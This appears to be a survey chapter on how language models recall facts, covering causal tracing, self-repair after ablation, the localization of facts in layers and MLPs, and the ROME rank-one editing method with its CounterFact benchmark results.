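When McGrath and colleagues removed layer 18's attention contribution on one prompt, layer 20's attention contribution grew. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing an attention layer there that directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect.

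According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits out of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model can't distinguish a fully dormant backup from a useless head, because neither removal has any effect. Gong and colleagues therefore remove each candidate twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much larger the effect is without the name movers. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads this procedure selected improved incomplete circuits more than adding random heads did.

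Researchers disagree about how regular self-repair is. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while several models processed general text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted a single explanation could cover it. They suggested that normalisation, the rescaling before the logits, may account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head tends to shrink the final state, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

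Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all. They had Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal of the one or two neurons that mattered most to the verdict. Let λ be 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite verdict. A later component's contribution E to the correct verdict then followed a straight line:

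E(λ) = own + γλ

With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 (invented values), the component contributes −1 in the ordinary run, 0.5 without the signal and 2 with the signal reversed. It follows the same rule in all three cases. Removing the signal only removes the component's opposition to it, although this looks like a backup switching on. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope (γ) reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

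An experiment on Pythia-410M in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly fits this account. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup response grew and the opposition from copy-suppressing heads almost disappeared. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) also report that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2. Still, Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested one task, on components they had picked for their link to words about truth, so their results are too narrow to overturn what Rushing and Nanda saw on general text.

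Setting a component's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt removes different amounts of signal, so the choice of method can change the estimate of how much the model compensates for the loss.

### What a trace needs to report

A reader can't interpret an indirect effect without knowing the settings that produced it. These include which tokens the researcher corrupted and how, the size of the noise and the number of draws, the metric and any rival answer, the part of the model restored, and the direction of the patch. The reader also needs the clean and corrupted baselines, preferably as logits for each answer, because the same change in probability can reflect very different changes in the model. If the experiment removes components, the reader needs to know the replacement value and whether later components could change in response.

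Lu and colleagues disclose most of this. They used one draw of noise per fact and one rival answer, and patched only the last position, so their results do not apply to the early site. They also chose the layer on 128 facts and tested it on 128 others, a useful precaution when a sweep tries dozens of layers and keeps the best. In Mixtral, the chosen layer 19 scored slightly lower than layer 21 on the new facts, and they describe it as part of a broader band.

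The averages also depend on how the facts were selected. Lu and colleagues screened 390 candidates for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral to get 256 usable facts per model. They kept a fact only if its answer was a single token and the clean and noisy runs differed enough on it. The averages therefore describe facts that noise disrupts, and the two models' averages come from different sets of facts.

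## How a fact is recalled, and whether it has one location

Based on their traces of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis of recall. Under this hypothesis, the MLP in each middle layer receives a state that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject which the model memorised in training. These outputs add up at the last subject token. Attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

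### What "localized" can mean

The hypothesis is that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues add that the choice and order of layers within the middle range do not matter, so any middle MLP could store any fact. They base this on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that exchanging layers in transformers changed their behaviour little. If this is right, changing the weights of one middle MLP should be enough to install a new fact. Meng and colleagues test this with ROME.

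However, even if a layer could store a fact, the trained model may not store it there. Suppose ten middle MLPs each add 0.3 units in the direction for "Seattle", and the model gives that answer once the total reaches 3. Changing the weights of any one MLP could make it add all 3 units, but in the trained model the fact is spread over all ten. This is consistent with the hypothesis, in which the MLPs' outputs accumulate.

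A fact can be localized in at least three senses. Recall may need only a few layers, happen at one token position, or depend on only a few parameters. None of these implies the others. A model could recall a fact about the Space Needle entirely at the token "le" and still need twenty layers to do it. A fact confined to one layer could still depend on millions of weights, since a single layer's W_proj matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million entries. Causal tracing restores hidden states, so it gives direct evidence about layers and positions but only indirect evidence about parameters.

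### Neurons as keys and values

The idea that MLPs store knowledge is older than causal tracing. In 2021, Geva, Schuster and colleagues argued that an MLP works as a key-value memory. Let x be the MLP's rescaled input, and call each entry of the longer vector σ(W_fc x) a neuron. The MLP's output is then a weighted sum:

m = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ

Here kⱼ is the activation of neuron *j*, and vⱼ is the *j*-th column of W_proj. Each neuron can be viewed as a small memory that responds to some pattern in the input and adds the fixed vector vⱼ to the hidden state, in proportion to kⱼ.

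Dai and colleagues looked for neurons of this kind one fact at a time. They used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They compared several prompts for the same fact to discard neurons that merely responded to a particular wording. They called the remaining neurons "knowledge neurons".

Meng and colleagues describe the same MLP as a linear associative memory, in which the key is the whole vector of activations and the value is the output of W_proj for that vector. Suppose an MLP has three neurons whose columns in W_proj are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the Space Needle activates them at 1, 2 and 1, the output is (2, 3). If the Colosseum activates them at 2, 0 and 1, it is (3, 1). Both landmarks use the first and third neurons, so deleting the third would damage the model's recall of both.

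The two views use the same algebra but differ on whether a few neurons account for most of the recall of a given fact, which is an empirical question. If they do, the fact is localized in few parameters. If the activations are spread across many neurons, as in the example, it may be impossible to assign the fact to anything smaller than the whole matrix, which it shares with very many other facts.

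### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Tracing hidden states does not show how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, testing each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts it had completed correctly. They describe three steps. The model adds many of the subject's attributes to the state at the last subject token, it moves information about the relation to the last position, and attention then extracts the attribute that completes the prompt.

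To see when information moves, they used attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. Suppose the last position gives 0.5 of its attention to the subject, 0.3 to the relation and 0.2 to itself. Setting the subject's attention score to minus infinity reduces its weight to zero and raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Unlike causal tracing, which tests which states carry enough information to restore the answer, a knockout tests which transfers of information the model needs. Information can still move in the layers before or after a blocked one, so they blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

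Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. So the last position takes in the relation first and then the subject. The order was the same when the prompt named the relation before the subject.

Measuring what the subject's state contains by then is harder. Geva and colleagues converted hidden states into token scores with the same step the model applies to its final state. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then computed an attributes rate, the share of the top 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%.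 The initial vectors of the name's tokens had much lower rates, averaging 19.3% in GPT-2 XL even for the best token in each name.

Most of the increase comes from the early MLPs. Zeroing the contributions of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This supports the claim that MLPs supply information about the subject, but in lower layers than Meng and colleagues emphasised. The attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge because it counts words that appear in text about the subject. A high rate shows that the state is related to the right topic, but the model might still be unable to give many of those words as answers. Converting intermediate states into token scores is also approximate, and less accurate in the early layers.

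Geva and colleagues applied the same conversion to each layer's attention contribution at the last position, and counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's final answer.

| Attention from the last position | Prompts with an extraction in at least one layer |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 68.2% |
| Only to the last subject token and itself | 44.4% |
| Blocked from the other words | 31.5% |
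| Blocked from the subject | 30.2% |

MLP contributions at the last position met the same criterion for only 31.3% of prompts. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the attention layers received the subject's states from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

Two results count against the localized factual association hypothesis, which holds that attention merely copies what the MLPs have recalled. First, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average among all tokens in the subject's own state, but first in the attention contribution, so some selection must happen between the two. A few very poor ranks could inflate that average, but they would have to be extreme. Second, in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head were enough on their own to map one of the subject's tokens to the answer, placing it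 among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model.

If those figures are right, part of the association between a subject and its attributes lies in attention weights rather than in the MLPs. But the analysis of the heads used the initial vectors of single tokens, whereas in a real run the heads receive enriched states. The analysis shows that some heads have weights suited to such facts, but it does not measure how much the prediction depends on those heads.

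### Linear maps and sums

Later work adds a step at the beginning. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the process this way. Attention in the early layers first gathers the tokens of a name at its last token, and the MLPs then look up attributes of the complete name. Some such gathering is necessary because "Jordan" alone doesn't identify a basketball player. The lookup that follows may have little internal structure. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so the model has to memorise each case, and its intermediate results need not correspond to any concept a researcher would recognise.

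Reading an attribute out of the enriched state seems to be simpler. Hochman and colleagues cite a finding by Hernandez and colleagues that, for many relations, though not all, an approximately linear transformation of the state s at the last subject token is enough. The transformation has the form W_r s + b_r, with one matrix and one constant vector for each relation *r*. Suppose the state for Michael Jordan is (3, 1), where the first entry represents his sport and the second his country. A map for "plays the sport of" would return the 3, and a map for "is a citizen of" would return the 1. The same state can therefore supply many attributes, as the enrichment account requires. Hernandez and colleagues built their maps from the model's own derivatives, so a good map approximates something the model computes, which one can't assume of a separately trained probe.

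A complication comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and concluded that several distinct and independent mechanisms contribute to the answer, and that their contributions add up. They call this pattern the additive motif. An example with invented logits shows how it could work:

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Sum |
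|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If these are the only candidates, the subject's contribution alone leaves Italy and Rome tied at 49% each, and the relation's alone leaves Italy and France tied at 47% each. Together, they put Italy at 84%. In such a model, no single component contains the answer before the last step, so a researcher would not find an earlier place where "Italy" first appears as the answer.

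This differs from the three-step account, in which the relation arrives first and serves as a query that picks an attribute out of the subject's state. Both may be partly right. Geva and colleagues saw attention extract the attribute in about two thirds of prompts, so other mechanisms may also be involved. According to Hochman and colleagues, earlier studies show that when the relation follows the subject in the prompt, the model can also enrich and extract at the relation's tokens and at the last position, using facts held in deeper layers. If so, the last subject token is not the only important position for recall.

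### How many layers a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues tested the first sense of localization, that recall uses only a few layers, more directly than a trace can. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly with a single-token answer. For each prompt they searched for a minimal path, which is a set of layers that can turn the subject's initial vectors into states from which the model gives the right answer, but can't do so if any layer is removed.

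Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The search needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence about Bill Gates, with a name of the same type and the same number of tokens. It proceeds as follows:

1. They find the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing of the name. To do this they "lock" the subject's states, which means copying the states after some layer into all higher layers at the same positions. If the model still answers "German", the later layers had nothing essential to add there. In the example, layer 9 is the first that passes.
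2. They feed Merkel's initial vectors directly into a higher layer, and give all the skipped layers the states from the Gates prompt. They call this isolating a path. Jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so that jump fails. Jumping to layer 4 still yields "German".
3. They take the output of layer 4 and again look for the highest layer into which they can feed it, which is layer 8. They repeat this until the path reaches a layer that passes the locking test.

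Filling the skipped layers with states about Bill Gates is a strict control. Later positions can still attend to those layers, but the states there hold information about the wrong person.

To look for alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the upper limit from step 1, so a path could end anywhere in the model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
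| Mean layer at which the primary path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The lengths count the initial vectors as a step, so the average primary path has about five transformer layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. That is a small part of the whole model, but more than one layer. The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen much better than Llama. Two thirds of Llama's primary paths use every layer up to the end point, and the average Llama path skips only 0.7 layers, compared with 2.0 in Qwen.

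The fact also doesn't become available at one definite layer. Hochman and colleagues took the state at the end of each primary path and gave it to all higher layers, while every lower layer received the other person's states. If that final state contained everything needed, the models should still have answered correctly, but Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. A further test suggests why. In about half of Llama's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer on the path had to pass information about the subject directly to later words, as well as preparing the state for the next layer. About 15% of all paths needed such a transfer as early as layer 0, where Hochman and colleagues had not expected the model to have computed the attribute yet.

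The model also doesn't seem to need an explicit record of which entity the prompt is about. Hochman and colleagues inserted states from each path into a different prompt, designed to make the model write out the name of the entity a state represents. They recovered the full name of a multi-token entity from only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The method may miss identities that the model represents in some other form, but the low rates fit poorly with the idea that a model first settles on an entity and then looks up its attributes.

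These results rule out the idea that one layer holds a given fact and recall consists of passing through it. They are weaker evidence against the localized factual association hypothesis than they appear to be. Suppose six layers can each add one unit of support for the answer "German", and the model needs three units to produce it. A minimal path then contains three layers, and removing any of them breaks it. There are 20 such paths, most of which skip layers. Yet this example fits what Meng and colleagues proposed, because outputs accumulate over a range of interchangeable layers.

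One experiment is evidence against the layers being fully interchangeable. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of each primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same prompt. At least one of these hybrids worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Hybrids should succeed more often if the layers all did the same job, but the rates may also be low because short paths leave few combinations to try and about a fifth of the prompts had no distinct alternative path. The number of layers a path needed also varied by relation. Naming a continent sometimes took fewer layers than naming a company's headquarters, but the ranking of relations differed between the two models.

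The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. The search always takes the largest jump that works, so without an upper limit it tends to move toward later layers. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the path's own latest state instead of states about another person, the primary paths barely changed in length, but the alternative paths ended even later, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information about the other person had made the model compute the answer earlier.

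Hochman and colleagues also caution that although the alternative paths work when a researcher forces the computation through them, a normal run may never use them, and they could be leftovers from training. But a greedy search with only two upper limits will miss many paths, so the true redundancy may be larger than they report. Because their patches replaced the states at all of the subject's tokens together, the experiment also doesn't show whether the last token of the name is special.

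### The early site in other architectures

Evidence on the second sense, one token position, comes from models built differently from GPT. Mamba is a language model with no attention or MLPs. Each layer is a single block, in which a recurrent module brings in information from earlier tokens by carrying a running summary of the text from left to right, and a gate controls how much passes through. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced 400 facts in the 2.8-billion-parameter version and found both the early site at the last subject token and the late site at the end of the prompt.

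Sen Sharma and colleagues corrupted prompts by swapping the subject, for example Pelé for Michael Jordan, so their comparison with a transformer of the same size, Pythia-2.8b, helps in judging the earlier GPT-2 XL results. Zhang and Nanda had found that the peak in MLP effects barely stood out in GPT-2 XL after a swap. In Pythia, Sen Sharma and colleagues still saw MLP outputs take effect at the early site and not at the late one. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because they measured probability, which tends to favour the last subject token, but it does show that the early site doesn't depend on adding noise.

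No component of Mamba acted strongly at the early site alone. The output of the recurrent module mattered only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models, and the gate's effect was slightly stronger at the early site but weak overall. When Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the severing experiment with Mamba's components, the matrix that produces each block's output was the most important at both sites. So recall in Mamba concentrates at the same position as in a transformer, but no separate set of weights specialises in it.

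Masked diffusion models provide a harder test. They start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every position can attend to every other, including later ones. The last subject token therefore lacks the obvious advantage it has in a GPT model, where it is the first position that can attend to the complete name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) nevertheless found the same early site at the last subject token in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, carried mainly by early to middle MLPs.

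Dream is weak evidence because it started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary left-to-right model, and may have inherited the pattern. LLaDA was trained from scratch, so its early site suggests that models come to use the end of a name for recall even when the architecture does not favor this. In both diffusion models, though, the peaks were lower and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models. The difference remained when Park and Jo compared facts that the two kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

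Some recent models combine attention with a recurrent module. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two such hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, by putting a small dictionary or list in the prompt and asking for one of its items. The models retained 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy when they kept only the attention record of the dictionary or list, but accuracy fell to zero when they kept only the recurrent state. Because the models had just read these items, the result may not carry over to facts stored in the weights. At most it suggests that attention would also extract the fact when a hybrid recalls one from its weights, which a causal trace could check.

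### Attention or MLPs, and how many parameters

Choe and colleagues found a large effect of early attention in Qwen-based models, which is the strongest challenge to the role of MLPs. They tested 17 models on 100 facts each. When they restored single components, the effect appeared at the last subject token and was concentrated in the fourth layer of the two Qwen-based models they examined most closely. They concluded that these models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention.

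Their own severing experiment led to a different conclusion. They selected the layers where the effects were most concentrated, severed either attention or the MLPs there, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Severed part | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31.3% lost | 10.8% lost | 8.3% lost | 0.1% gained |
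| MLPs | 69.5% lost | 89.4% lost | 83.6% lost | 83.6% lost |

On this measure, the Qwen-based models depend on MLPs about as much as LLaMA does, and less on attention than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. They trust a third experiment more, in which they zeroed five layers' contributions at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens still resembled words associated with the subject. Blocking early attention reduced this count substantially in the Qwen-based models, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had shown no clear attention effect at that token under restoration. The results for one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models were inconsistent.

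The three experiments are consistent with one another if early attention in these models mainly gathers the parts of a name at its last token. Restoring attention's contribution would then help a great deal because it supplies the name, and blocking it would ruin recall because the MLPs would have no name to look up. Severing it would do little whenever the restored state already contained the gathered name. The facts could then still be stored in the MLPs. Nobody has shown that this explanation is right, but until someone rules it out, a large effect of early attention is not evidence that attention stores the facts. Park and Jo's traces are also consistent with it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, they found an early attention effect that was secondary to the effect of the MLPs.

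The third sense of localization, few parameters, has the least support. Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to testing it, because each expert is a separate block of weights. Lu and colleagues singled out one of the 128 experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its contribution was specific to the fact. When they restored its contribution from a different fact's prompt, the gain in logit difference disappeared (the change was −0.032). But when they ranked the active experts on each prompt by their effect, its average rank was 2.9, so on many prompts other experts had larger effects. They also patched only the last position, so the expert may be handling an attribute that earlier layers had already looked up from other weights.

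## ROME: changing one fact with a rank-one weight update

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test their hypothesis that a single middle-layer MLP can store any fact. The method changes only one matrix in the model, the W_proj of one layer. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME has to change that matrix's output for the Space Needle while changing its output for everything else as little as possible.

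### A matrix as a memory

ROME treats the matrix W as a linear associative memory, with the neuron activations as the key and W's output as the value. Kohonen and Anderson described such memories in 1972.

Suppose the key (1, 0) should return (2, 3) and the key (0, 1) should return (5, 1). The matrix with rows (2, 5) and (3, 1) does both. It must then return (7, 4) for the key (1, 1), because a linear map sends a sum of keys to the sum of their values. If (1, 1) should return something else, no matrix of this size can return the right values for all three keys. In GPT-2 XL the matrix has 6,400 columns, so it can return freely chosen values for at most 6,400 keys, and with more keys it can only approximate them.

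The usual approximation minimises the total squared error. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values they should return, the best W satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

ROME assumes that training left W at this optimum. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody has a list of the keys and values that training stored.

### Deriving the update

Let k be the key for the Space Needle and v the value that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME chooses the matrix W′ that minimises the error on the old pairs, ‖W′K − V‖², subject to W′k = v. W′ must therefore map k exactly to v, though it may map the old keys to their values slightly less accurately than before.

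The standard technique for a constrained minimum introduces an unknown vector L (a Lagrange multiplier) to enforce the constraint. Write C for K Kᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′C = V Kᵀ + L kᵀ

The old matrix satisfies WC = V Kᵀ. Subtracting this leaves (W′ − W)C = L kᵀ, and if C has an inverse,

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into W′k = v gives the remaining unknown:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

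The formula no longer contains the old values V, so ROME needs only C and the new pair. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of that row vector and it has rank one. In GPT-2 XL, the column's 1,600 numbers and the row's 6,400 determine the change to all of the roughly 10 million weights in the edited matrix.

The matrix C is the second moment of the old keys. Its diagonal entries are large for neurons that are often strongly active, and its other entries record which neurons tend to be active together. To see what C protects, take any other key x. Its output changes by

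(W′ − W)x = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is the share of the edit that x receives, and it equals 1 when x is k. Because the fraction uses the inverse of C, similarity between x and k counts much more in directions that ordinary keys rarely use than in directions they use heavily. The edit therefore mainly affects inputs that share what is unusual about the key for the Space Needle.

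Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys they collected by running the model on random Wikipedia articles. They included every token, not just subject names. C therefore protects the matrix's behaviour on ordinary text in general, rather than on a specific list of facts. C can be a sum or an average, because any constant factor in it cancels out of the update.

### A two-by-two example

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C be a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Four old keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1) would produce this C, so the first direction is more common among the old keys. The new pair is k = (1, 1) and v = (1, 3).

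1. The old matrix returns Wk = (1, 1), so the error to correct is v − Wk = (0, 2).
2. C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), because the inverse divides the first entry by 4.
3. (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
4. L = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6).
5. The added matrix L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6).

The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6), and it returns (1, 3) for k, as required.

If one leaves C out and treats all directions alike, the added matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It also returns (1, 3) for k, but it treats the old keys differently:

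| Old key | How many | Change to the output with C | Change without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Total squared change | | 3.2 | 5 |

Including C reduces the total damage by moving most of it onto the rare key, which is damaged more than it would be without C. An edit can therefore score well on average and still do considerable harm to a few facts whose keys resemble the edited key in unusual ways.

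A key close to k, such as (1, 0.9), receives 92% of the edit. This matters because the key for the Space Needle varies slightly with the text before its name, and the edit should work in all of those contexts.

### Finding the key and the value

ROME has to find k and v before it can use the formula. It computes the key, k, by running the model on text that ends with the subject's name and reading the neuron activations at the name's last token, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. Since attention brings in information from earlier words, Meng and colleagues put short random passages, generated by the model itself, before the name and averaged the resulting keys. They report using 50 passages of 2 to 10 tokens in the main text of their paper, but 20 in an appendix, half 5 tokens long and half 10. Using no passages lowered the overall score from 89.2 to 86.1, while using more or longer ones made almost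 no difference.

ROME searches for the value vector for "located in Paris" by gradient descent, since the vector can't be looked up directly. At each step, it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a candidate vector, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts the candidate to reduce the sum of two terms. No weights change during this search.

One term is the negative log probability of "Paris" after the prompt, averaged over the random passages. It falls from about 4.6 at a probability of 1% to about 0.1 at 90%.

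The other term penalises what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, a change in what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with those of the unedited model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the unedited model assigns probability 0.8 to "tower" and 0.2 to "city", and a candidate value changes both to 0.5. The divergence is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

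The penalty is necessary because the key, like every state at the end of the subject's name, does not depend on the relation. The edited matrix therefore returns the same new value whether the sentence is about location or design, and that value has to lead to "Paris" in the first case and still lead to the right architect in the second. ROME's search tests this only indirectly, through the one prompt about what the subject is.

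The search stops after 20 steps, or earlier if the combined loss falls to 0.05. ROME then inserts the pair with the formula above. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one GPU.

### CounterFact and its measures

An existing benchmark, zsRE, tests editing methods by having them insert true facts, then checks for damage on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on the unrelated facts before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of seven methods, so the check was too easy to pass. Changing a fact about the Space Needle is unlikely to affect a question about an unrelated subject, but much more likely to affect one about another landmark in Seattle.

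They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with a false fact for an editor to write into the model. The model usually gives a false fact a low probability before the edit, so an editor gets little credit for predictions the model was already inclined to make. In one record, the editor has to move the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also contains two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. It also includes openings for longer texts, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by".

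CounterFact has three main measures:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the true one on the original prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same share on the reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the true object still has the higher probability.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one poor result lowers it sharply. An editor with scores of 100, 100 and 10 would get 25 overall, whereas the ordinary average is 70.

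These measures compare only two possible answers. If the model gives "Glasgow" 2% and "Ankara" 1%, the edit counts as effective even if a third city is the top prediction. The benchmark therefore also reports the average difference between the two probabilities. For longer texts, it measures whether they become repetitive and how closely their vocabulary matches that of Wikipedia articles about things that share the new property.

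### Results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested the editing methods on 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J. They compared ROME with fine-tuning, which trains one layer's MLP weights on the new statement by gradient descent, and with constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight may move. They also tested MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits, and a method that modifies knowledge neurons.

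| Model and editor | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 14.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
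| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Nearly every method could make the model repeat the new statement, but only ROME also carried the change over to paraphrases without spreading it to the neighbours. Its neighbourhood score was 75.4, less than 3 points below the unedited model's 78.1. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases. The edit therefore weakened when the wording changed, although the paraphrase score of 96.4 does not show this.

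The knowledge-neuron method barely changed the model. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the view that a few neurons hold each fact. Meng and colleagues ran a reimplementation with default settings, and the method may have needed tuning for GPT-2 XL.

In the longer texts, the edited model did more than repeat the new fact. After ROME changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him working with the physician Joseph Lister. It still wrongly placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. However, the penalty on essence drift did not always work. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

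Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the unedited GPT-2 XL, from ROME and from constrained fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than the fine-tuned model's, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. Despite this difference in fluency ratings, the two editing methods scored almost the same on the automatic measure of repetition (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning).

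Meng and colleagues also tested ROME at different combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best when the key came from the last subject token, where paraphrase and neighbourhood results both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18. They took the match between these results and the early site as confirmation of their causal traces.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, where tracing had found strong attention effects at the end of the prompt. The model then repeated that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but still called it a symbol of France when asked what it is. After a ROME edit, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome. The two edits differed in both the weights they changed and the method they used. Constrained fine-tuning also generalised poorly when applied to MLP weights, so the failure may come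 from fine-tuning as much as from the choice of attention.

ROME also works without an MLP. Sen Sharma and colleagues applied it to Mamba-2.8b and got high scores across a range of early to middle layers by editing any one of three matrices in a block. But generalisation dropped after about layer 43 for the matrices that compute the gate and the block's output, and it was poor in the early layers for the matrix that feeds the recurrent module.

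### Editing thousands of facts

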